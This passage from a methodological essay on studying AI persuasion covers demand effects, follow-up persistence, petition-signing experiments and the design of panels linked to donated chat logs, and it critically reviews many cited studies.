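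Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, change a feature inside the language model instead of asking for it in a prompt. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They strengthen one feature while the model writes, then measure whether its presence in the text rises steadily with the size of the intervention. Another model rates whether the text is still coherent. Researchers can then discard features that respond erratically or make the text incoherent. But Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the intervention is rarely "surgical" and will probably also change related features.

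Adjusting for a numerical representation of the whole text doesn't isolate the effect of one feature, because a representation detailed enough to capture all the other differences also captures that feature. Suppose half the messages about the congestion charge cite a study. The adjustment would need pairs of messages that differ in whether they cite a study but match on everything the representation records, which is impossible because it also records whether they cite a study. A cruder representation allows the comparison but misses some of the other differences.

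Feldman and colleagues propose removing from the representation whatever the feature predicts, then adjusting for the rest. In simulations with real texts and artificial outcomes, this gave much more accurate estimates than adjusting for the full representation. But it can't be a complete solution, because if messages that cite a study are also longer, removing everything the citation predicts also removes the difference in length. In a simple linear version of the method, the estimated effect of the citation would then still include the effect of length.

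*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) presents a method for finding which feature of a text has the largest effect. In the main example, an instructor wants to write a course description that attracts more students. The subject and prerequisites have to stay fixed, so the method searches only for differences in style. A persuasion study could similarly hold the evidence fixed and search for differences in tone.

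This requires separating content from style, which nobody can yet do cleanly. Wibisono and Wang note that changing one feature of a text can also change its topic and meaning, and they say existing research aims for measures of style that are less entangled with content. In arguments, it isn't even clear where style ends and content begins. Writing "traffic fell by 15.3%" instead of "traffic fell by about 15%" might be only a choice of style, or readers might infer from it that someone measured carefully. These methods can help researchers find side effects of a prompt, but someone still has to read the messages and decide which differences matter.

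### What to ask participants

Checks on participants should cover the route that the researchers tried to change and at least one that they did not.

| What the researchers change | What participants' answers should show | What to check for side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reasons | Higher ratings of how well the reasons support the charge | How often participants think the claim came up |
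| Number of repetitions | Greater familiarity with the claim, and better recognition of it in a list that includes claims nobody made | Estimates of how many people support the charge |
| Apparent agreement | Higher estimates of how many people support the charge | Recall of the reasons |
| Warmth of the AI | Greater closeness to the AI | Recall of the reasons |

If the strong-reasons messages also differ in some other way, such as being friendlier, the comparison is confounded. But if the messages differ only in their reasons, and participants feel closer to the AI that gave good ones, the reasons caused the closeness. Any attitude change that results from that closeness is still argument-driven by the counterfactual definition.

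Perceived argument strength is the hardest of these answers to interpret, because people who already agree with a conclusion tend to rate the arguments for it as stronger. This is partly bias, since supporters may accept an argument at a glance while opponents look for flaws. But it can also be reasonable, because someone with good grounds for thinking a conclusion is false has some reason to doubt an argument for it.

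Costello and colleagues ran into this ambiguity in their second experiment. Before the conversation, participants rated how weak they found the arguments they had previously heard against their conspiracy theory. Compared with the control group, the conversation reduced belief by about 16 points among people one standard deviation below the average rating, and by about 9 points among people one standard deviation above it. People who rated the arguments as weaker may dismiss counterevidence in general, or their theories may have been closer to the truth, so that the counterarguments really were weak. The researchers decline to choose between these explanations.

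One partial solution is to have each person rate two arguments for the same conclusion. Suppose a supporter of the congestion charge rates a strong argument at 8 and a weak one at 6, while an opponent rates them at 5 and 3. The supporter rates the weak argument higher than the opponent rates the strong one, but both see a difference of 2 points. If agreement raises both ratings equally, it cancels out of the difference. People outside the main experiment can do the ratings, so that the task doesn't influence its participants.

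### When to ask, and how much to believe

If people rate the arguments before reporting their attitude, the rating can change the attitude it is supposed to explain. It makes them think about the arguments again, and someone who has just rated a case 8 out of 10 may feel obliged to support its conclusion. If they rate the arguments afterwards, they can adjust the rating to fit the attitude they have just reported.

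Researchers should usually measure attitudes before giving the manipulation check, since attitudes are the main outcome. If they need to keep each measure from influencing the other, they can give the check to a separate random group that never reports its attitude. They can also randomize the order to see whether it changes the results. If strong reasons add 5 points of support when the attitude question comes first and 9 when it follows the check, answering the check first probably accounts for the other 4.

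The conspiracy study included a Belief-First Rating group to test a related order effect. Initial belief was 82.5 in that group and 80.5 in the baseline group, whose members explained their evidence in detail before rating their belief. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Asking people directly what changed their minds doesn't work well, because to answer correctly they would have to know what they would have thought after a different conversation. Most users of biased autocomplete denied that it had influenced them, although their attitudes had shifted. Costello and colleagues also found that some participants whose belief had fallen slightly denied having been persuaded, and others said they already agreed with the AI, even though it had argued against their theory. The question's wording may have contributed, because people whose rating had fallen received a question that assumed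 they had found something persuasive.

GPT-4o, which sorted these explanations into categories, also made mistakes, such as labeling a comment about missing evidence as praise for the evidence. Still, about 35% of participants in the evidence-based versions credited facts or logic, compared with 5% in the No Facts group. GPT-4o was not given the version each participant had received, so this gap is a useful check that people noticed the difference between the conversations, but it isn't evidence that the facts changed their minds.

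### Demand effects

A demand effect occurs when participants guess what the researchers expect and adjust their answers to match. Many chatbot studies clearly carry this risk. For example, a participant rates the congestion charge, talks to a chatbot that praises it, and then rates it again on the same scale.

Demand effects matter less when the researchers compare two persuasive conversations. An AI disputed the participant's theory in both the baseline and No Facts groups, so an equal wish to please would not affect the difference between them. But the wish may not be equal, because people might find it easier to go along with an AI that has given them a reason.

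Economists have a method for putting bounds on experimenter demand effects. In both the treatment and control groups, researchers tell some randomly chosen participants that they expect higher ratings, tell others that they expect lower ones, and tell the rest nothing. These invented averages support the charge.

| | Told to expect lower ratings | Told nothing | Told to expect higher ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
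| Unrelated conversation | 39 | 40 | 41 |
| Conversation about the charge | 48 | 50 | 51 |

The ordinary estimate is 50 − 40 = 10 points. Allowing for demand, the effect could be as small as 48 − 41 = 7 points or as large as 51 − 39 = 12. These bounds assume that an explicit statement moves people at least as much as their own guess would and doesn't make them do the opposite. The bounds also have sampling error, so the experiment needs enough people in all six groups.

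The Overt group in the conspiracy study resembles one part of this design, because its participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds. Their belief fell slightly less than the baseline group's. If people had mainly been complying, making the goal explicit should probably have increased the effect. But the AI's goal is not the same as the researchers' expectation, the disclosure may have put some people on guard, and no group received the opposite message. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against a large demand effect and doesn't set a limit on the effect's size.

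Researchers can also make their purpose harder to guess, for example by mixing the attitude question with unrelated ones or placing it in what appears to be a separate survey. At the end, they should ask participants an open question about what the study was testing before asking anything more specific.

### The Hong Kong study of moral judgments

Most of these problems come up in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Its 53 participants rated how immoral eight events were on a scale from 1 to 9, including one where a manager promoted a relative who performed poorly. After each rating, participants spoke to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same event again.

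In half the rounds, the chatbot discussed the event and was prompted to encourage leniency if the participant's rating was above 5, or strictness if it was below 5. In the other rounds, a control chatbot discussed something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the chatbot encouraged leniency, and were 6.8 at the follow-up. Among the 26 who also had at least one conversation that encouraged strictness, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after those conversations and were 4.7 at the follow-up. Control ratings hardly changed on average.

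The chatbot nearly always pushed toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. The study's main index counts this drift as persuasion in the rounds about the event, but in the control rounds it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so drift from the two ends partly cancels out. A supplementary analysis corrects this by using only control events that started on the same side of 5. Both immediate shifts remained, though the evidence for the lenient one was fairly weak (p = 0.045). The conversations therefore probably moved people's judgments. Over the next two weeks, control ratings that had started above 5 also fell, while ratings in the lenient rounds held steady. So the lenient effect seems to have shrunk relative to this control, even though it looks larger when compared only with the first rating.

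Participants rated the two chatbots as about equally likable and convincing. The researchers take this as a sign that people were unaware of the influence, but someone can notice that a chatbot is taking a side and still like it. The researchers don't report asking participants whether they noticed an attempt to persuade them.

The ratings don't identify a mechanism either. Both prompts asked for the same respectful, neutral tone, so similar likability ratings are unsurprising. At most, the similarity suggests that a difference in liking didn't cause the difference in attitude change. Even that is uncertain, because with 53 people the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

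The convincingness rating is more puzzling, because a chatbot that changed moral judgments scored no higher than one that chatted about pets. "Convincing" probably meant something different in the two kinds of conversation, and the question didn't measure argument strength at all. If so, the result doesn't show that the first chatbot's arguments had no special force.

The persuasive prompt told the chatbot to restate the event, ask for the participant's reasons, offer a principle or a common-sense fact, introduce considerations on one side, and summarize. The change could have come from those considerations, from reasons that participants produced themselves, or from repetition. Five minutes of thinking about the event could also have contributed, since the control chatbot never mentioned it.

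The study took some precautions against demand effects. It excluded psychology students, and participants were told that the experimenter couldn't understand Chinese, the language of the conversations. But participants rated the same event on the same scale immediately before and after each conversation. At the end of every round, they also rated how convincing the chatbot was, so from the second round onward they had a hint about the study's purpose before giving their post-conversation rating of the event.

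A few changes would have made the results much more informative. The researchers could have chosen the chatbot's direction at random for every event, regardless of the first rating, so that drift toward the middle wouldn't look like persuasion. The control chatbot could have discussed the same event under the same prompt without the instruction to push in a direction. Another version of the chatbot could have offered poor reasons instead of good ones. The researchers recorded every conversation, so raters who didn't know the intended direction could have judged which way the chatbot pushed and counted its reasons.

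To test awareness, the researchers could have asked participants at the end of the session whether the chatbot had taken a side on each event, and if so, which one. When the chatbot's side is assigned at random, people who noticed nothing should name the correct side about half the time. Randomly varying what participants were told about the expected result would have helped to bound demand effects.

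### A short checklist

1. Before the experiment, write down which features of the text and which answers from participants the treatment should change, and which it should leave alone.
2. Generate test conversations under every prompt and read some of them.
3. Have people count claims and judge argument quality in a sample from every group, without knowing the group, before relying on a model's ratings.
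4. For features that should match, choose an acceptable difference in advance and show that the confidence interval lies within it.
5. Measure perceived argument strength, familiarity, closeness and perceived consensus after the main attitude question, or in a separate random group.
6. Bound demand effects when the main comparison is between a persuasive conversation and an unrelated one.
7. Ask what participants thought the study was about, then whether the AI took a side, and only then whether it influenced them.
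8. Report failed checks, and keep every participant in the main comparison whether or not they passed, because dropping people for their answers after treatment undoes the randomization.

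## Follow people up and measure what they do

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions within minutes of the conversation. Measuring them again weeks later might help identify what caused a change, because the elaboration likelihood model predicts that attitudes based on careful thought about arguments last longer than those based on cues. If so, a change that lasts for months is probably argument-driven. The follow-ups so far provide little support for this inference.

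### How much of the change lasts

In several experiments, researchers contacted people again weeks or months after an AI had argued with them, and four of these allow a rough comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues followed people up in the first of their British experiments. Lin and colleagues did so after an American experiment in which the AI argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people discussed British policies with an AI or a human persuader. The fourth is the original conspiracy study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which talking to GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief by about 20%.

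| Study | Delay | Share of the immediate effect that was left |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | One month | 36% and 42%, in two sets of conversations |
| Lin and colleagues | Over a month | About a quarter, but not reliably different from zero |
| Costello and colleagues | Two months | Nearly all |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The conspiracy result stands out, but it has needed correction. *Science*, which published the study, issued an expression of concern after Costello and colleagues found inconsistencies in their dataset, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. They released corrected data in September 2026, which still show a fall of about 20% and an effect two months later. They called the effect "undiminished" in the original abstract, which Nieman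 Lab quotes, but say only that it "remained" in the corrected version. The follow-ups also cover only the first of the two experiments, which had 748 people after the correction.

The topic may explain part of the difference. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory may rarely hear it defended again, while a voter in an election campaign hears from the other side every day.

Lin and colleagues' own estimate of persistence is higher than the one in the table. They used a regression to predict each person's change at follow-up from their change right after the conversation, adjusting for their first rating. The slope was 0.34, which they interpret to mean that about a third of the effect persisted. They prefer this method because it is more sensitive. In their simulations, it detected persistence in 85% of scenarios, compared with 41% when they compared the randomized groups.

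But those simulations assume that the first two ratings contain no random error. Suppose nobody's preference changes, but each rating is off by a few points. Among people with the same first rating, those with a higher second rating probably like the candidate slightly more, so their third rating will tend to be higher too. If the errors are small, independent and equally large each time, the slope will be close to 0.5. A slope of 0.34 is therefore weak evidence that the persuasion lasted.

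The comparison of randomized groups doesn't have this problem. At follow-up, the difference in candidate preference was 26% of the original difference and could easily have been due to chance. The pro-Harris conversations still raised the share of people who said they would vote for Harris by 3 percentage points compared with the pro-Trump ones, but there was no lasting effect on the share who said they would vote for Trump.

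The longest follow-up is more informative. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). An effect that lasts for months is unlikely to come only from participants trying to please the researchers.

The researchers also use this result to test the elaboration likelihood model. The AI wrote long replies almost instantly, which may have given people less opportunity to evaluate its claims and think of objections. If so, its effects should have faded faster than those of the human persuaders, but 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'. This is only mild evidence that people thought carefully about the AI's claims, because the interval for the human persuaders ranges from none of their effect lasting to about a quarter of it.

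### Lasting change with less argument

Some forms of influence that rely less on evidence may last too. In *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, a GPT-3.5 chatbot discussed legal kidney markets and free trade. It used utilitarian arguments (about consequences), deontological arguments (about duties), emotional appeals or narratives. All four shifted attitudes at first, and most of the changes remained a week later. After seven weeks, only the narratives still had an effect.

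This doesn't mean that the effects of stories last longer than those of other arguments. One group can show a statistically reliable effect and another fall just short, even when the two effects are nearly the same size. When the thesis combined all the strategies, there was still a change at eighteen weeks. A story can also contain good reasons.

*Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) compared factual corrections with roleplay in a follow-up experiment with 554 British adults. One chatbot answered people's concerns about refugees with evidence, while another had them imagine scenes such as leaving home or arriving at a border and describe what they thought and felt. Compared with a chat about cats and dogs, the roleplay raised support for refugees by 7.7 points out of 100 immediately and 5.9 points two weeks later.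 The factual corrections raised it by 2.2 points at two weeks.

Neither of the two-week effects was statistically reliable, so the experiment only suggests that the effect of roleplay lasts. The roleplay also had twelve rounds, compared with six for the corrections. Its effect may also have been partly argument-driven, because imagining a border crossing can make people think of good reasons to help.

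A third example is *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), an experiment with 400 people. Intellectual humility is a willingness to accept that one's beliefs may be wrong. Reflective conversation with an AI raised it by 0.187 points relative to the control group. The measured difference was the same 14 days later, but the uncertainty is large enough that about half of the gain could have disappeared.

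### Why persistence cannot identify the cause

Argument-driven change can fade if people forget the evidence or hear a good reply to it, while part of the illusory truth effect, which is exposure-driven, lasts for at least a month. Persistence would still be a useful clue if argument-driven change usually lasted much longer than exposure-driven change, but several other things also affect follow-up results.

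Renewed exposure can make a short-lived effect look lasting. Suppose the woman who discussed the congestion charge keeps using the same chatbot, and it mentions every week that the charge cuts traffic. Each mention could renew the effect, so her support could look stable after two months even if each mention's effect lasted only a few days.

A control group helps account for what people hear elsewhere, but only if the first conversation doesn't affect what they hear later. People who favor the charge after the conversation may read more articles that support it. Some of the lasting difference between the groups would then come from the articles.

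Studies with repeated conversations can show how change develops. The *Talk2AI* (2026) dataset followed people who discussed the same topic with the same AI model over four weeks, and measured persuasion session by session. To find out whether a change lasts without further contact, researchers could stop the conversations early for a random half of participants and test everyone later.

The follow-up also has to include the control group. In the Hong Kong study of moral judgments, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the index of persuasion nearly doubled in the two weeks after the conversations, from 0.087 to 0.158. But the index for the control conversations rose too, so the gap between the two groups grew only from 0.107 to 0.128.

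Dropouts can also bias the follow-up results. Suppose a conversation raises support by 10 points, and the 70% of people who return a month later have kept 5 of those points. If the other 30% kept none, the true remaining effect is 3.5 points, but the follow-up estimate will be 5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues' estimates of 36% and 42% use only people who answered both surveys. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, 16% of people did not return, and assuming that they had gone back to their original views lowered the slope from 0.34 to 0.25.

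The bias is worse if different kinds of people drop out of each group. For example, people annoyed by weak reasons may be less likely to answer the second survey. In the ten-month follow-up, about 69% of people returned, with similar rates in the AI and human persuader groups. The AI's advantage also remained in calculations that allowed for differences in who dropped out.

Even if nobody drops out or is exposed again, a lasting overall effect doesn't show which part of it lasted. These numbers are invented, and they measure support for the charge in points above the level in a control group.

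| | Right after the conversation | A month later |
|---|---|---|
| Strong reasons | 10 | 6 |
| Weak reasons | 4 | 3 |
| Difference (the argument-driven part) | 6 | 3 |

After a month, 60% of the effect of the strong-reasons conversation is left. The argument-driven part has halved, while the exposure-driven part has only fallen from 4 points to 3, so the 60% figure overstates how well the argument-driven part lasted. None of the follow-ups above included a group that received weak reasons, so their results can't be separated into these two parts.

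### Persuading people to sign petitions

Even a lasting change of opinion may not affect what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both opinions and actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each person was randomly assigned a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs, and then talked with an AI for about seven minutes. The control group talked with the AI about an unrelated topic.

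Afterwards, everyone could sign the petition. People who said yes counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website, agreed to receive emails from the organization behind the petition, and submitted the form.

The persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave the organization an extra 4.9% of their study bonus, on average. The conversations had a small effect on a repetitive clicking task that earned money for the organization, but this depended largely on one petition about child poverty.

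The first experiment combined five AI models with three kinds of prompt, making 15 conditions. The second compared eight persuasion strategies. For each condition, the researchers calculated the average effects on support for the petition and on signing it, and how much people said they had learned. They then checked whether conditions that were high on one measure were also high on another.

| Correlation across conditions | First experiment (15 conditions) | Second experiment (8 conditions) |
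|---|---|---|
| Learning and the effect on support | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Learning and the effect on signing | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| The effect on support and the effect on signing | 0.05 | 0.18 |

The kinds of conversation that taught people most, by their own account, changed opinions most. But they did not produce the most signatures.

The prompts show the same pattern. In the first experiment, telling the AI to give information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other prompts, but the effects on signing were about equal. In the second, the information strategy was among the best at changing opinions but had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through increasingly specific commitments raised it by 20.6. The prompt that raised signing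 the most, by 23.7 points, let the AI combine all the strategies.

### What the correlations can show

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that information drives changes in attitudes but not in behavior. The claim about attitudes has fairly good support, although people who have just been persuaded may also feel they learned more. The claim about behavior is less certain.

Each correlation is based on very few data points. With 15 conditions, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.55; with eight conditions, the range for a correlation of 0.18 is −0.60 to 0.79. The effects are also uncertain. The first experiment had roughly 430 people per condition, so each effect on signing could be off by several percentage points in either direction, and this noise makes a real correlation look weaker.

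The correlations also compare conditions rather than individuals, so they can't show whether the people who learned more were the ones who signed. Even if they were, learning may not have caused them to sign, because people who care about a cause may both pay more attention and be more willing to act.

A correlation near zero could also occur if information had a large effect in every condition. People may need a few facts about a petition before they will sign it, and every strategy may have provided those facts. Learning them could then account for 10 points of the increase in signing in every condition, and the correlation would still be zero because further facts added nothing. The information strategy raised signing by 16.2 points compared with an unrelated conversation, so information didn't prevent people from acting.

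The comparison between strategies is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the strategies at random. It shows that asking an AI for more facts is probably not the best way to get signatures. But it can't establish that the signatures were exposure-driven, since no group received weak reasons or had a conversation without reasons.

Part of the explanation seems to be that opinions and actions changed in different people. Attitudes moved mostly among those who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilization. A supporter may need a reminder, a plan or a direct request, but doesn't need another argument against facial recognition.

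The American election experiment supports the same conclusion. The AI changed candidate preferences mostly among people who opposed the candidate it supported. It changed people's stated likelihood of voting mostly among those who already supported that candidate, where the effect was about 2.5 points.

Mobilization fits neither argument-driven nor exposure-driven attitude change, because the person's attitude may not change. A study could mistake mobilization for persuasion by measuring only signatures, or miss it by measuring only attitudes.

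Effects on behavior may also be short-lived. In the comparison with human persuaders, a conversation with an AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The AI used facts about what a donation achieves, but the experiment did not test a version without those facts.

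### What to measure at follow-up

A good follow-up would test people who received strong reasons, weak reasons or an unrelated conversation. It should measure their opinion, what they remember, how they respond to new counterarguments, whether their views on related issues have changed, and what they do.

Researchers can easily measure memory by asking people, after they have rated the issue, to write down the reasons they remember, but the results are hard to interpret. In the election experiment, people who remembered something about the conversation did not keep reliably more of their attitude change than those who remembered nothing, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a large difference. The Waterloo thesis reports that a vivid memory of the conversation predicted attitude change, while an accurate memory of the argument did not.

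Someone can be convinced by traffic figures, change their opinion and then forget the figures, so these results don't necessarily count against argument-driven change. Testing memory is more useful for showing whether people can still explain their view, and whether they would know to reconsider it if the figures turned out to be wrong.

Counterarguments provide a better test. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that attitudes based on careful thought will resist them, but someone who responds to reasons should also give way to a good objection. Suppose the strong case for the congestion charge compares ten cities with a charge to similar cities without one. Researchers could tell a random third of each group about a serious flaw in that comparison, such as new metro lines that opened in several of the ten cities at the same time as the charge. Another third would read a weak objection,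 and the rest would read nothing about the charge. If people responded to the reasons, learning about the flaw should shrink the gap between the strong-reasons and weak-reasons groups, while the weak objection should leave it mostly intact. The flaw has to be real, so researchers would need to choose the evidence with this test in mind.

Changes in related views can show what people took from the conversation. In the original conspiracy study, discussing one theory also reduced belief in unrelated ones. People may have learned an argument that applies widely, such as that large secrets are hard to keep, or they may have become more reluctant to endorse any conspiracy theory. To separate these explanations, researchers can ask about some issues the evidence applies to and others it doesn't, but that the same people tend to support. Evidence that a congestion charge cuts traffic is a reason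 to support one in a neighboring city, but not to support a ban on plastic bags. If support for both rises equally, the evidence is probably not the cause.

To measure behavior, researchers could offer real petitions for and against the charge, right after the conversation and a month later. They should give each petition to a different random group each time, so that signing once doesn't affect the later result. They should also record whether people supported the charge beforehand, and randomly vary whether the AI asks them to act. If strong reasons lead more former opponents to sign than weak reasons do, the arguments probably changed their behavior. If the extra signatures come from existing supporters, and appear only when the AI asks for them, the request is the more likely cause.

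## Measure the mechanisms in a whole population

Suppose a yearly survey finds that support for congestion charges rose by 6 points among people who use a chatbot every week, and by 2 points among everyone else. The extra 4 points are linked to AI use, but the survey doesn't show whether AI caused them, let alone whether people responded to reasons, repetition, apparent agreement or attachment. Researchers studying a population have to start from whatever people happened to discuss with a chatbot, whereas experimenters can decide what it says and to whom.

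This survey is invented because no representative survey seems to have established a real shift of this kind. But many people could be influenced. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults said they use chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they search for information with them. Pew Research Center also runs a panel whose members answer surveys repeatedly, and 5,119 of them answered questions about AI in February 2026.

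*Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) uses an earlier survey of that panel to test whether people who use generative AI think differently about AI's impact, after accounting for age, education, ideology and other background characteristics. It treats any link as purely descriptive, because people with certain attitudes may be more likely to start using AI.

Following the same people over time reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Weekly chatbot users may live in bigger cities, where councils spent the year debating a charge, so the extra 4 points could come from local news.

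### What researchers could record

Each mechanism needs a different measurement. The verdicts in this table say where researchers could get it.

| Mechanism | What to record | What would confound it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument-driven change | The reasons people give for their view, and whether the AI gave them those reasons first | The same reasons appear in the news, and people find reasons to fit a view they already hold | Only in experiments |
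| Mere exposure and illusory truth | How often the policy's name and each claim about it appeared in a person's chats | People who care about an issue ask about it more and hear more about it elsewhere | Measurable with company data |
| Social proof | How many others people think support the policy | People assume that others share their view, and support may really have risen | Measurable now |
| Emotional attachment | Attachment scales, and time spent in personal conversations | Loneliness and other circumstances may affect both attachment and opinions | Measurable now |
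| Self-persuasion | How often people wrote about the policy with the AI's help | People ask for help in defending views they already hold | Measurable with company data |

The exposure-driven mechanisms and self-persuasion each depend on an amount that researchers can record, such as repetitions or hours of writing. Identifying argument-driven change requires knowing what would have happened with worse reasons, and no survey or chat log contains that comparison. Even for the other mechanisms, the recorded amount doesn't show how much it changed people's minds, and measuring that requires one of the designs described below.

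Researchers can still learn something from people's reasons. In the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to explain their attitude in their own words before the conversation, and any change in it afterwards. Researchers could ask members of a panel for their reasons every year, then search each person's chats for new reasons that the AI raised before the person did.

Some matches will be coincidences, because people also read about traffic elsewhere. Suppose 30% of people whose chatbot cited traffic figures now mention traffic, compared with 22% of similar people whose chatbot did not. The excess of 8 percentage points may still include people who came to like the charge through repetition and gave the first reason that came to mind, which is likely to be one the chatbot gave. Asking people how much they learned is easier but has the same weakness, since people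 can feel they have learned a lot from poor evidence.

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) warn in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that researchers may credit argument quality for effects that depended on how users saw the AI. In transcripts of the original conspiracy conversations, they found people who dismissed the chatbot as naive or too trusting of what others had told it. A panel should therefore ask people in advance what they think the AI knows and whose interests it serves.

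Measuring how often a claim was repeated requires the chats themselves, because people will think a claim came up often if it feels familiar. The relevant chats are also rare. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by the AI company Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with its model Claude in September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.5% concerned elections or voting. A particular claim about congestion charges would be far rarer, so a study of a few hundred people's chats would rarely find it.

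Velez and colleagues also had a good way to account for differences in interest. To predict how many openings for persuasion each participant would give, they replayed conversations from before the experiment under the persuasive prompt and counted how often the chatbot brought up basic income. The third of participants with the most predicted openings later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third. The covert persuasion did not work detectably better on people with more predicted openings. This is some evidence against a strong effect of repetition, but the 95% interval for the extra effect per standard deviation of predicted openings runs from −0.045 to 0.038, which is wide compared with the average effect of 0.034.

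To measure social proof, researchers can ask respondents what percentage of people in their city support the charge. They can also ask about friends and family, as Costello and colleagues did for conspiracy theories in their second experiment. If people's estimates of support rise before their own support does, social proof is more plausible than the reverse, in which people's own support raises their estimates. Yearly surveys are too far apart to show the order, so the panel would need to answer about once a month.

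Researchers can measure attachment with existing scales. Kirk and colleagues asked how much people relied on the AI and how comfortable they felt sharing personal information with it, in addition to their questions about sadness and feeling understood. Total hours of use are a poor substitute for these scales, because many heavy users use AI for work. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 84% of ChatGPT users said they used it most often for productivity.

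The AI systems also change from year to year. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the models' relationship-seeking rose by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. If attachment rises in a population over the same period, the cause could be more relationship-seeking models, longer use or a change in who uses them.

People have fewer occasions to persuade themselves than to be informed. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines 248,935 political messages that users sent to chatbots, taken from public collections of chats, and classifies 64.7% as seeking information or explanation and 13.0% as writing or drafting. A company could count such drafts, but it often couldn't tell whether the user believed the text or was doing homework.

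### Link a panel to donated chat logs

The most direct way to connect attitudes with conversations is to collect both from the same people.

1. Recruit a random sample of the population, and measure attitudes, perceived support and attachment.
2. Ask the members who use AI to download their chat history and donate it.
3. Count the claims, reasons and mentions of majorities in each history, without looking at the person's attitudes.
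4. Repeat the survey and the donation every few months, and compare each person's change in attitude with what the AI told them in between.

The last step removes the influence of stable traits, such as a lifelong dislike of cars, but not of things that change. For example, if a council announces a charge, a woman who lives nearby may ask her chatbot about it and also read three newspaper articles.

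Researchers have shown that people will donate their chats, although not yet in a representative panel. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right of access under European data protection law to obtain their full ChatGPT histories, then donated them and answered a survey. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so we can learn little about occasional users from the study.

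When donating chats is optional, most people decline. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for talking with AI characters. Only 237, or 21%, donated their chats, for an extra $20. Their chats still came to 464,687 messages. People with embarrassing chats are probably less likely to donate, and those chats may matter most for attachment.

The study addressed this with Heckman selection models, which first predict who donates and then use that prediction to correct the main estimates. The correction is most believable when some factor affects donation but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. A panel could create such a factor by randomly offering some members $10 for their chats and others $50. If the higher payment brings in people whose attitudes changed differently, the researchers learn something about those who still didn't donate.

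People also drop out of panels. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and, after an average of 12 months, surveyed 439 of them again, a loss of 63%. Sustained social use was associated with lower well-being, which the paper attributes mainly to less in-person contact, based on a mediation analysis with the usual weaknesses. Because the study measured well-being rather than opinions, it is more useful as an example of what such a panel can collect than as evidence of how attachment affects values.

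Chatbots adapt to what they remember about a user, so researchers can't replace donated chats by asking questions from a fresh account. In the Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same election questions just before the midterm elections, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies rated the partisan slant of every answer. A panel could repeat this each month, which would show how the chatbot answers its actual users, even on topics they don't raise themselves.

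Privacy limits what researchers can do with the chats afterwards. The transcripts behind *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* are mostly unavailable, partly because they contain personal data and partly because someone could use transcripts labeled with persuasion results to train more persuasive models. The researchers released measures computed from the transcripts instead. An AI company could similarly count how often each claim appeared in consenting panel members' chats and share only the counts. Such cooperation is possible, since OpenAI gave researchers access to conversation data for the month-long study by Shi and colleagues.

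### Encourage some people to use AI, or to stop

Chat logs can't show what people would have thought without the chats. To find out, researchers can randomly encourage part of the panel to use AI, for example by offering to pay for a subscription. They then compare everyone who received the offer, including those who didn't accept it, with everyone who didn't receive it.

Suppose the offer raises the share of people who discuss the congestion charge with an AI from 20% to 60%, and average support is 1.6 points higher in the group that received the offer. If the offer affects support only through these discussions, the effect on people who had one because of the offer is 1.6 / 0.4 = 4 points. That assumption would fail if the offer itself drew attention to the charge, so researchers should encourage AI use in general and let participants choose the topic.

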